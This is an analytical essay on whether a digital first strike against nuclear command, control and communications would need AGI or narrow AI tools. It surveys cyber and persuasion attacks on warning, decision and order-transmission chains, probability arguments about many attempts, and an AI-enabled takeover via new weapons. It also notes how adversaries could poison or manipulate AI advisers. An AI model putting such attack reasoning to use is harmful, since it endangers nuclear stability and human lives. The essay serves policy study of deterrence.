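# Does a Digital First Strike on Nuclear Systems Require Artificial General Intelligence, or Would Narrow Tools Suffice?

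## What a digital first strike would have to achieve

A digital first strike is an attack on the software, data and human judgement that a nuclear-armed state relies on to retaliate. It aims to prevent retaliation while leaving the weapons intact. Concern about such attacks predates today's AI. According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, led President Ronald Reagan to start the first study of cyber vulnerability within the US Department of Defense. People now also disagree about what kind of AI system such an attack would need, in large part because they have different attacks in mind.

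Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by making the likely consequences too severe. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) traces the influence of one version, mutual assured destruction, back to the late 1950s. This doctrine holds that if two opponents both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, neither will launch a large attack, because devastating retaliation is nearly certain. Military planners have nonetheless long considered counterforce, an attack on the opponent's nuclear weapons, because a successful first strike of this kind could start and end a war within hours.

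A second strike is retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. A state can count on one only if enough of its nuclear force would survive. To help its weapons survive, the United States spreads them among missiles in hardened silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

In a March 2026 interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy said that although the US economy is roughly fifteen times the size of Russia's, the US has little leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough, because pressing too hard raises the risk of nuclear war. A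 state that could prevent its rival's second strike would largely escape that limit.

Lalwani listed three ways to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy the rival's entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks the rival uses to decide on and order retaliation. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate is no longer credible. A digital first strike would target the command networks. Bombs and anti-satellite weapons can also attack those networks, and Winter-Levy thinks AI might help to aim them, but he regards cyber operations as the most plausible way for AI to contribute to such an attack, and also as the hardest to assess.

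### What the command system does

Those networks are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 includes the people, procedures, sensors and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and pass orders to its nuclear forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026) compare it to a nervous system in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Because people are part of NC3, trying to mislead them is as much an attack on it as breaking into its computers.

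The American system is large, and there seems to be no agreed count of its parts. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, while Lalwani counts more than 150 systems. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100, and that many conventional networks and sensors also feed into the nuclear ones. That may be why it is so hard to say where the nuclear system ends.

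In an attack, the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system first has to provide warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track it through the middle of its flight. The assessment that reaches the President draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, to guard against a single faulty sensor starting a war. The official term for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3, is dual phenomenology.

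In the United States, the President alone then decides how to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command and control describes an emergency conference that the President would join after a warning. Military advisers can counsel him, but they must pass on and carry out his order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows the process through an imagined Russian attack. An attack from another continent might leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and missiles from a nearby submarine only a few minutes. In that time, officers have to judge whether the warning is real, and the President has to hear the options, pick one (or none) and prove his identity.

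The Pentagon's command centre and US Strategic Command then turn the decision into a short coded message and send it by several separate routes at once, expecting at least some to stay open. Finally, crews in silos, submarines and bombers check that the message is genuine and carry out the order, which no one person can do alone. Nobody can recall a missile after launch, though bombers can turn back after take-off.

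The Pentagon's list of NC3 functions also covers planning and the upkeep of the forces, which go on all the time. For a digital first strike, the chain from warning to launch matters most. Retaliation needs every stage of that chain to work, so an attacker could in principle target any of them, but each stage can be carried out in more than one way.

The system must meet two requirements, which Cortino and Murphy call "always/never". A launch the President orders must always be possible, and a launch the President has not ordered must never happen. A digital first strike tries to make the system fail the "always" requirement. The two requirements are in tension because each check against an unauthorised launch is also a step that must succeed before retaliation can proceed. An attack could also accidentally make the system fail the "never" requirement, for instance if corrupted warning data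 appeared to show incoming missiles.

### Disruption, delay and disarmament

An attack on this chain can succeed to different degrees. It can disrupt the chain, so that some functions fail for a time. It can delay retaliation long enough for a physical strike to land. Or it can disarm the target, so that no retaliation is possible.

Suppose an attacker causes a disruption that stops data from one chain of ground radars from reaching the warning centre for twenty minutes. Satellites can still detect launches, the President can still give an order and the links to the submarines still work. The disruption makes an attack harder to confirm and quite possibly puts the victim on alert. To cause it, the attacker needed to exploit one weakness in one place.

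Suppose the attacker aims for delay and its missiles are half an hour from the victim's silos. It has to keep the victim's leaders and commanders from completing their conference until the missiles have landed. This requires blocking every route by which a decision could get through, all at once and in time with the missile launch. Deception could cause some of the delay. Shanahan expects adversaries to use AI to corrupt senior leaders' judgement, for example with fabricated recordings, and leaders who spend ten minutes arguing over whether a warning is real lose as much time as they would if their communications failed for ten minutes.

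How much a delay helps the attacker depends on when the victim planned to fire. A state with a launch-on-warning policy fires once its sensors detect incoming missiles, before they land. If it were delayed by half an hour, it would lose the missiles in its silos. A state that plans to ride out the attack and then retaliate has already accepted the loss of much of what the first missiles hit, so the same delay would harm it far less. To gain more, the attacker would have to keep the command system disabled for as long as it takes to find the submarines and mobile launchers. Hays describes a third posture, launch under attack, in which a state waits for the first detonations. He also notes that the United States deliberately does not say which posture it would follow. An attacker therefore could not know in advance how long a delay it needed.

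To disarm the victim, an attack must ensure that no silo, submarine or bomber crew ever fires, even if leaders try for days to reach their forces. Software alone would have trouble doing this, because the warheads would still be there and technicians would be working to restore the links. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly; if there is a cyber weakness, they think it might lie in the systems that transmit launch orders. The attacker would have to keep the whole command system down indefinitely or use the pause to destroy the forces physically. In the second case, the digital attack is only the first stage of a splendid first strike, and the attacker still faces the usual difficulty of finding every weapon. A single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according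 to Winter-Levy, and some states have arranged for retaliation even after their leaders are gone.

Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear retaliation looks smaller once one asks which grade each author means. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of the US Congress worry about whether NC3 could operate under cyberattack, a concern that requires only disruption. Winter-Levy, who doubts that AI will end deterrence, describes delay when he says that a cyber operation could buy time to track submarines and mobile launchers. Goldstein and Salib set the bar at disarmament. They argue that deterrence breaks if one power's AI disables another's arsenal, letting the first power threaten a nuclear strike without fear of reprisal. Someone who says that hacking tools can already threaten NC3 may therefore agree on every fact with someone who says that no AI could remove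 a second-strike capability.

### Neighbouring terms

"Digital first strike" is not an established term in strategic studies, and the nearest terms each mean something slightly different.

Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, raised the possibility of a "splendid first cyber strike" in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The strike he described would disable a retaliatory cyberstrike. He did not claim, at least in that passage, that AI could prevent nuclear retaliation, so citing him for that claim reads too much into the phrase.

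"Left of launch" means acting before an opponent's missiles leave the ground. According to The New Republic, the doctrine combines predicting a launch with degrading the assets needed for it, in order to prevent the opponent from striking first. A digital first strike might use some of the same techniques, but its purpose is to prevent retaliation for one's own attack.

Decapitation means cutting a state's leaders off from its nuclear forces, either by killing them or by severing their communications. Some writers use the word more loosely. A summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* applies it to a cyberattack on a nuclear response, while Goldstein and Salib write of decapitating an arsenal, which is closer to disarmament. Winter-Levy's phrase "counter-NC3 campaign" is probably the nearest in meaning, though he was talking about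 malware, not persuasion.

### Narrow tools, AGI and superintelligence

The terms for AI are also used inconsistently. A narrow tool is an AI system built or used for one kind of task, such as finding software flaws or writing persuasive messages. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) uses a stricter definition, limited to systems that are designed for specific tasks within well-defined limits and cannot carry what they have learned from one field to another. One of its examples is the rule-based software that identifies missile launches. The first definition also covers a large language model that its operators use only to find software flaws, even though it was not designed as a narrow tool. Whether such a model should count as one is disputed, and OpenAI describes the boundary between specialised and general models as increasingly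 blurred.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Goldstein and Salib use the stricter definition from OpenAI's charter, under which AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. RAND's researchers use the term for a theoretical system that outperforms human abilities, according to The Washington Times (2025).

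Mitre asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers, and he treated this as a problem of AGI. But the example involves only programming, so someone who thinks narrow tools would suffice could accept the whole scenario and describe it as many copies of one very good tool.

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The nuclear debate treats it mostly as a source of weapons that nobody has yet thought of. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that superintelligence might produce a weapon that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. That description leaves open how long the systems would stay disabled and whether submarine crews could still fire.

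There are three positions on what a digital first strike would require. The first is that narrow tools for hacking and for influencing people could carry it out if the attacker gave them enough inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. The second is that it would take AGI or superintelligence. The third, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy lean towards, is that no AI is likely to do it reliably enough for a government to risk its survival on the result.

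## The case that narrow tools would suffice

Nobody seems to have argued the whole of the narrow-tools view in print, though several authors hold parts of it. Put together from those parts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state's ability to retaliate depends on ordinary software and on people.
2. Attackers have compromised both before, without today's AI systems.
3. Finding software flaws and persuading people are separate skills, and an AI system could be very good at either while being poor at most other things.
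4. More inference compute buys more attempts, and an attacker doesn't need most of them to succeed.
5. So an attacker with enough compute could prevent retaliation without AGI.

This is a reconstruction, and its conclusion goes further than the authors who support its premises.

### Software and people as targets

Lindsay (2019) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that a credible nuclear threat takes not only warheads but also a system of technologies and organisations linking weapons and warning satellites to political leaders. Much of that system runs on computers, according to Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he said they guide missiles, help bomber pilots find their targets, show leaders how many missiles are coming and carry the President's conversations with advisers. Since the United States stopped nuclear testing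 in 1992, it has also relied heavily on computers to judge whether its warheads would still work.

Lin adds that in another sense the weapons do not depend on computers at all, because people have to act at several points before a launch. An attacker trying to block a launch could try to mislead any of those people, but people can also work around a computer that has failed.

The word "ordinary" in the first premise also needs qualifying. Lin (2021) notes in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* that the technology controlling US nuclear weapons predates the Internet, and he worries most about what happens as the military replaces it. A tool that excels at finding flaws in current commercial software may be less useful against a system that has little in common with that software. The premise will probably become more accurate as the military modernises its systems.

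There is good evidence that military software can be compromised without AI. In slides from December 2021, Lin lists what the Pentagon's own testers did to its systems. They took one hour to get into one system and one day to control it fully. They could watch operators' screens in real time, and operators sometimes detected them and did nothing. Program officials still maintained that their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. But the list covers Pentagon systems in general, so it is weak evidence about nuclear command. Lin also reports that security measures kept out remote users, though not insiders or people near the equipment, and an AI tool working from another continent is a remote user unless somebody carries it in.

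The evidence about people is thinner. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, used Facebook's feed in 2016 to gather large groups of like-minded users and gradually prime them for disinformation. Those users were members of the public, not officers following a rehearsed procedure. False alarms are a closer parallel. Lin told the Hoover Institution that the United States has several times come close to believing it was under attack when it was not, and that safeguards stopped its leaders from ordering a counterattack. These cases show that bad data can reach the people who decide whether to launch. However, those people held back, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

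This evidence supports the case for disruption fairly well. Lin goes further, listing among the risks to the United States a deliberate cyberattack that leaves it unable to use nuclear weapons when it should, for instance in retaliation. One way an attack could do this is by disconnecting the country's leaders from its nuclear forces. That scenario is close to the conclusion of the narrow-tools argument, and it involves no AI. But Lin doesn't estimate its probability, and he told the Hoover Institution that the Defense Department considers its network for communicating with forces in the field fairly secure today.

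### Separate skills, with people to join them

Daniel Kokotajlo, who studied risks from AI at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that persuasion is not an "AGI-complete" problem, meaning that a system could become good at it without being able to do everything else a person can. Most of his examples already existed in weak form, such as software that analyses an audience, feeds that select people's news, and chatbots. Another example was a "coach", a program that analyses someone's past conversations and advises a human on how to win that person over. He expected tools like these to improve a lot before AGI arrived.

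Kokotajlo's post is about ideologies and public debate. He says worse public reasoning could make a third world war more likely, but he does not discuss nuclear command. He also expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve alongside it. The post's subtitle, "AI takeover without AGI or agency?", suggests a bolder claim than he was making, and he later called that wording a mistake.

His reasons for expecting progress also fit mass persuasion better than an attack on a command system. He points out that software can learn from millions of conversations with similar people, and that a coach which makes requests 30 percent more likely to succeed would be a big deal. In an election it would be. But there are few launch officers and only one president, so an attacker has hardly any similar conversations to learn from, and a 30 percent improvement on a tiny chance is still a tiny chance.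 (A later section takes up the persuasion experiments.)

Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, argues that AI is narrowing the gap between the hacking abilities of states and those of everyone else. He was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected companies for defensive work. He worries about water utilities, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and despite the title, he says Mythos is not comparable to a nuclear weapon in destructiveness. People also disagree about whether a model like Mythos counts as a narrow tool.

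Even if both skills can exist without general intelligence, a digital first strike would still require someone to choose the targets, gather intelligence on them, time the attack to match the missiles and notice when the plan is going wrong. That work takes general intelligence, and the best reply for the narrow-tools view is that the attacker's own officers and analysts already have plenty of it. The comparison should then be between a state with AGI and a state with narrow tools, which is much more capable than a narrow tool acting alone.

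A toy example from an online discussion of AI risk illustrates the same point. It involves an AI system that plays nuclear strategy the way the game-playing program AlphaZero plays chess, picking targets superbly but unable to do anything else. Many companies could build such a system, but only the United States, Russia or China has an arsenal large enough to benefit from it. Combining a mediocre AI with that rare physical capability might give the first of them to do so a decisive advantage, at least for a while. Combining one with a large surveillance programme or an unusual amount of computing power could have the same effect. The person who proposed the example thought it unlikely that the first country to get such a system would risk a first strike.

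In this example, the AI makes a physical attack more effective but the warheads do the disarming, so it illustrates a splendid first strike more than a digital one. It still suggests how narrow tools could help an attacker without directly disarming the victim. If they could delay the victim's decision by half an hour, the attacker's missiles might do much of the disarming.

### What many attempts can buy

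Krishnan argues that an attacker needs to find only one exploitable flaw in a target, while a defender has to find and fix every flaw in every system before anyone else finds it. Lin similarly told the Hoover Institution that each feature added to a complex system is one more thing that can go wrong, and the adversary has to find only one of them. More compute adds to the attacker's advantage by letting it search more places. Kokotajlo thought more compute could also help an attacker trick people. He imagined a virus that talks people into letting it through almost as well as a human con artist could, and that spreads further as it acquires more compute.

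If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. As an illustration with invented numbers, if *p* is 1 percent, 300 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. One success may be enough to disrupt a command system, so this is a strong argument that narrow tools could do it.

But to disarm a state that can send its orders by several routes, an attacker has to close every one. The asymmetry then favors the defender, who needs only one route to stay open. If there were eight independent routes and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of closing each, it would close all eight only about two times in three.

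More compute seems to solve this as well. At 1,000 attempts per route, the chance of closing all eight rises above 99.9 percent. If the assumptions held, then, compute alone could take an attacker from disruption to something close to disarmament, and the narrow-tools view would be right. Much therefore depends on the assumptions, and there are at least three ways they could fail:

- The attempts may not be independent. If a model misses a flaw because of some gap in its abilities, it may miss the same flaw a thousand times.
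- The attempts may not be free. A defender who notices the first fifty can change the system, go on alert or disperse its forces.
- Some routes may have no flaw that the attacker can reach, in which case *p* is zero and no amount of compute helps. One such route is enough for an order to get through.

The calculation applies particularly badly to people. Kokotajlo observes that someone who steals a copy of an AI system can use huge amounts of compute to experiment on it until they find the exact input that makes it comply. He presumes that this would not work on humans. An attacker cannot copy a president and test deceptions on the copy, so they would get one real attempt at misleading a particular leader during a particular crisis, perhaps with a few variations.

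This could change if states used AI systems as advisers. Many of the experts whom RAND consulted for a 2018 report worried that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Because such an adviser is software, an attacker who obtained a copy could rehearse against it. A defender's decision to install one would therefore strengthen the argument that narrow tools would suffice.

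### The extra premise

To show that narrow tools could disarm a state and not just disrupt its forces, the argument must therefore assume that the attacker can block every route to retaliation at once and keep them all blocked for as long as necessary. Its usual supporters do not state this premise. The task would be much easier if the routes shared a hidden flaw, because a single discovery could then block several of them. Otherwise, the attacker has to combine many separate successes into one coordinated attack that nobody can fully test in advance.

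Delay requires a weaker version of the same premise, because the attacker has to close the routes only until its missiles land. But it must also have missiles that can destroy their targets.

Lin gives another reason for doubt, although he was discussing the use of AI in nuclear systems, not attacks on them. He said AI works some of the time, with no way to predict when it will fail. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the worry applies to attackers too. A tool that usually works is excellent for disruption but much less attractive when one failure could mean nuclear retaliation.

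### Modest AI, and modest claims about it

One way to avoid the extra premise is to claim less about what AI will be able to do. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) came out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants from nuclear security, AI research and government. The report looked ahead to 2040 and focused on AI that makes substantial progress but remains fallible and worse than humans in at least some respects. It set aside superintelligence as having only limited relevance to the future of nuclear warfare, on the grounds that it would transform the world beyond recognition and save or destroy humanity in the process.

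Geist and Lohn were mainly concerned about the tracking of enemy missiles. They warn that even a modest improvement in piecing together data on the missiles' locations could seriously undermine a state's sense of security. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* quotes this passage. They add that such a capability is destabilising even if a rival only believes it exists, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works fully.

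The workshop participants were divided on whether tracking would succeed. In the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, argued that most learning systems can be fooled by design, so states could use deceptive inputs to hide their launchers.

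This is good support for the idea that AI well short of AGI could unsettle deterrence, but not for a digital first strike, because finding missiles is a step towards bombing them and a frightened state can respond. Geist and Lohn read Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as such a response, with Russia hoping to use AI to make sure it could still retaliate. A modest gain in tracking could therefore make everyone more nervous while leaving retaliation at least as certain as before.

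Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also argue that AI which already exists, or is clearly on its way, can raise existential risk without AGI by acting as a "risk factor", something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. They suggest that an AI arms race between two nuclear states could become military and raise the chance of a first strike, and that it could matter if one state got better at protecting its own intelligence or obtaining its rival's. A higher chance of an attempted first strike is serious, but their claim is modest because it is not about whether the strike would work.

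A commenter in the online discussion of the toy example took this argument to its extreme, pointing out that an AI does not have to be able to win a nuclear war if leaders are convinced that it can. For that purpose, the commenter said, it might as well be a magic 8 ball. That conviction would be enough to start a war, but the victim could still retaliate. It is also unclear how easily leaders would be convinced. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asked whether a president would accept an AI system's claim to know with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are.

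Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a bolder claim about what AI could do to deterrence, but he has a much more capable system in mind. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, covered in Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he writes that he is not totally sure the nuclear deterrent would hold. He suggests that AI could find and strike submarines, conduct influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or launch a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches. The last two are attacks on people and software, much as the narrow-tools view imagines. But losing the satellites would mainly hurt a state that planned to fire on warning, and it would not stop a submarine crew from firing later.

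Amodei names some of the same targets, but his scenario doesn't support the narrow-tools view because the AI in it is what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks today's models can already have a powerful psychological influence on some people, but the AI he describes as one that could change most people's beliefs at will is a much more powerful version that gets to know them over months or years.

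One of Amodei's footnotes may lend a little support to the view that narrow tools would suffice. He thinks attack and defence in cyberspace could be fairly well balanced in general, and that the danger comes when one country has the most powerful AI in the world, because others then cannot defend themselves. If the size of the lead is what matters, a country with a large enough lead in hacking alone might be able to do a good deal of the damage he fears, though Amodei does not say so.

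## The case that it would take AGI or superintelligence

To disarm a nuclear state by digital means, an attacker would have to close every route to retaliation at once and keep them all closed. Some authors think that only AGI or superintelligence could make something that hard possible. Their case tends to mix two claims:

- AGI or superintelligence would be enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
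- Nothing less would be enough.

Even if AGI or superintelligence would be enough for a digital first strike, narrow tools might be enough too. Only the claim that AGI or superintelligence is necessary conflicts with the narrow-tools view, and the best-known writers on this side argue almost entirely that it would be sufficient.

### Why a narrow tool might fall short

Still, there is a reasonable argument for the second claim. Outsiders know little about any country's nuclear command system. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that there is much less public information about American NC3 than about other nuclear infrastructure. Much of the software is old, and many of the systems have no connection to the internet. Attackers can't easily probe them either, because a defender who notices can fix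 the flaw. An AI system would therefore have to make sense of a secret, unfamiliar system from very little evidence, then do the same for the next one, which may work quite differently. Under Mishra and Reiner's strict definition, a narrow tool could not do this, because it cannot carry what it has learned from one field to another. It is less clear whether a narrow tool could do it under a looser definition.

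The attacker also has to plan for deception. Defenders can use decoys, spread false information about their procedures or let an intruder believe an attack has worked. To see through this, the attacker needs some understanding of how people and military organisations behave, which skill at finding software flaws doesn't provide. Coordination is difficult even without deception. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack with existing American weapons would take months of coordination between the Air Force and the Navy, and that any error or leak would be catastrophic.

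But the attacker's own officers could do much of this work. Anyone claiming that the work needs AGI would have to argue that human planners are too slow or too few, and nobody seems to have done so in detail.

A more promising reason to think a first strike would take AGI is that it may need new technology. If an attack on the command system only delays retaliation, the attacker still has to find submarines and stop missiles, which may require equipment nobody has built yet. Designing that equipment could take progress in many branches of science and engineering at once. Most writing on AGI and nuclear deterrence is about this possibility, and hacking gets surprisingly little attention.

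### How much hacking could do by itself

In his March 2025 testimony to the Senate, Mitre gave a "splendid first cyber strike" as an example of a "wonder weapon" that AGI might suddenly produce. That strike would stop the victim from hacking back, not from firing its nuclear weapons, so the testimony is not an exception. The clause that makes this clear is in both Mitre's written testimony and the official hearing record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025).

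The video transcript on RAND's page for the testimony leaves that clause out, which makes him easier to misread. The consequences Mitre listed also fit the narrower meaning. He mentioned the military balance in key regions, the spread of dangerous capabilities and a faster technological race, but not the end of nuclear deterrence. He also didn't claim that producing such a weapon would require AGI, only that AGI "might" produce one. A narrow tool could be very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

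In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also rank hacking below nuclear weapons, classing an AI cyberweapon as "subnuclear" even though they expect a great deal from superintelligence. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He writes that the first superintelligences alone would "perhaps" be enough for a decisive advantage, for example by using hacking to shut down the armed forces of countries without superintelligence. His discussion of nuclear deterrents, however, relies mainly on sensors, drones and missile defence. There he mentions something close to a digital first strike only in a parenthesis, which gives "remotely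 deactivating all the nukes" as an example of a completely new technological paradigm. He doesn't explain how it might work.

Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, though he suggests that attackers could use flaws discovered by AI to confuse or delay its operators. In his longer analysis, he says AI research can help most directly with cyberattacks, because the work is almost entirely software and intelligence. But he also calls cyberattack the hardest method to guarantee, and warns that a target that detected the preparations might go on alert. He doubts that attacks on communications could completely remove a prepared country's ability to retaliate.

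Even writers who expect AI to transform warfare mostly treat hacking as a way to delay a response. This only weakly supports the claim that AGI would be enough for a purely digital disarming strike, and it doesn't support the claim that such a strike would require AGI.

### New weapons from automated research

Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that a state with superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, mainly because it could invent new weapons so quickly. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped the US-led coalition defeat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead. He expects better sensors to find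 a nuclear power's submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

The comparison has a weakness, because losing 31 tanks hardly mattered to the coalition, whereas 31 surviving warheads could be a catastrophe for the attacker. Aschenbrenner also points to Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted "99%". The other 1 percent would be three missiles, which would have done far more damage if they had carried nuclear warheads.

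Goldstein and Salib discuss Aschenbrenner's claim and remain unsure about it. They accept that a country with AGI could use the equivalent of 100 million Alan Turings to attack its rivals' cyber defences. But nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards (the first ones contained no computing equipment), and missiles can run on technology that engineers in the 1950s would have recognised. A missile submarine is a small metal tube in a vast ocean, and physics limits how much usable information about its engine noise can travel through churning seawater. They write that the most common mistake in discussions of AI is to underrate how much it could change, and the second most common is to assume a godlike AI that can do anything.

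Other kinds of sensor might get around the limits on sound. Hendrycks and colleagues think advances in sensors and missile defence could erode mutual assured destruction, and argue that superintelligence would speed up military innovation of every kind. But an invention still has to become a working weapon. Mitre told the senators that, judging by the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a new technology matters more than reaching the breakthrough first. This weakens Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of mere months could be decisive, because a military would struggle to build a worldwide submarine-tracking system and learn to use it in that time.

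Pimpale's version of the argument relies much less on unknown technology. He lists six things that an attacker must do together in a successful counterforce strike:

- stop the victim from launching on warning;
- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

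He argues that these have protected deterrence because meeting them at the necessary scale costs too much, not because it is physically impossible. AI could lower that cost by automating most of the design and engineering. Satellites and underwater drones might then track submarines, and more precise missiles might allow much smaller warheads. He thinks this could reduce expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, making an attack easier for leaders to contemplate.

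Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the economics favour the attacker. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender.

That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale says AI-assisted research could cut military hardware costs by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, but a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. (In his longer analysis he writes of "orders of magnitude".)

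Pimpale's figures for two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest that even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales, administration and similar work for another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 percent of their costs, a reduction by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from production and components. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there. A star tracker, which helps a satellite measure its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 even though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand.

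Pimpale's argument relies heavily on missile defence because even a good first strike would probably miss some weapons. He writes that the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with 55 percent accuracy, and that cheaper production might make it feasible to add thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors, because a defender who doesn't know where a launch will come from has to spread them around the whole planet. At that rate, 100,000 would stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and far fewer if the missiles accelerated faster. This might be enough after a first strike that had destroyed almost everything, but not against an intact arsenal of several hundred missiles.

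A digital attack would help mainly with the first of the six requirements, preventing launch on warning. Pimpale considers this the part of a first strike that depends least on AI. Existing weapons can already leave the victim with very little warning.

### What the victim could do in the meantime

All these plans take time, which the victim can use to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts from the idea that deterrence survived earlier inventions partly because they arrived slowly. The essay argues that the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had obtained a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had not yet fielded a nuclear submarine. AI could produce a jump of that size by automating military research.

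The author considers three ways to exploit such a jump. One is a splendid first strike on the victim's weapons or its command system. The author thinks a large technological lead might make this possible, but not with enough certainty to justify the risk. The attacker would have to hit everything at once. It might have to use many warheads on wide stretches of ocean to be confident of destroying the submarines, and the victim could cheaply add decoys. The command system would be similarly hard to destroy because it has so many people and links, and possibly automatic systems for retaliation. The author thinks an attack on it would more realistically delay decisions by a few minutes or hours while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons.

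The attacker could also try to block the retaliation with missile defences. These would be extremely expensive and slow to build. Even the US government's optimistic estimate for its planned Golden Dome system is three years, long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the work. Missile defences also wouldn't stop a bomb that arrived by torpedo, stealth bomber or smuggler. But the author finds it plausible that an attacker could combine defences with a first strike, so that each compensated for the other's failures.

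The remaining option, which the author calls escalation management, avoids an all-out strike. The leading state would build up its economic and military advantage and demand one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war, perhaps with help from superhuman persuasion. But nobody can reliably predict which demand would lead to nuclear war.

The author thinks that whether the United States could undermine deterrence with a large enough lead in AI depends on the country. For China the answer is "Probably not", because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its second strike. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might decline until nuclear weapons were its only source of influence. The Soviet Union's collapse shows that a nuclear power can lose without a military defeat. Smaller nuclear states would be more vulnerable to both economic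 pressure and a disarming strike. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state more time, which helps only if the state can develop or obtain advanced AI.

Goldstein and Salib think a threatened state might use the time in dangerous ways. The United States could spread launch authority among more people, so that killing the President would not delay a response. Other states could build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place and cause a nuclear winter, which would make missile defence irrelevant. These measures would all raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. They would also make a digital first strike much less attractive. If a dead hand fires when cancellations stop arriving, cutting the victim's communications could cause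 the retaliation the attacker wanted to prevent.

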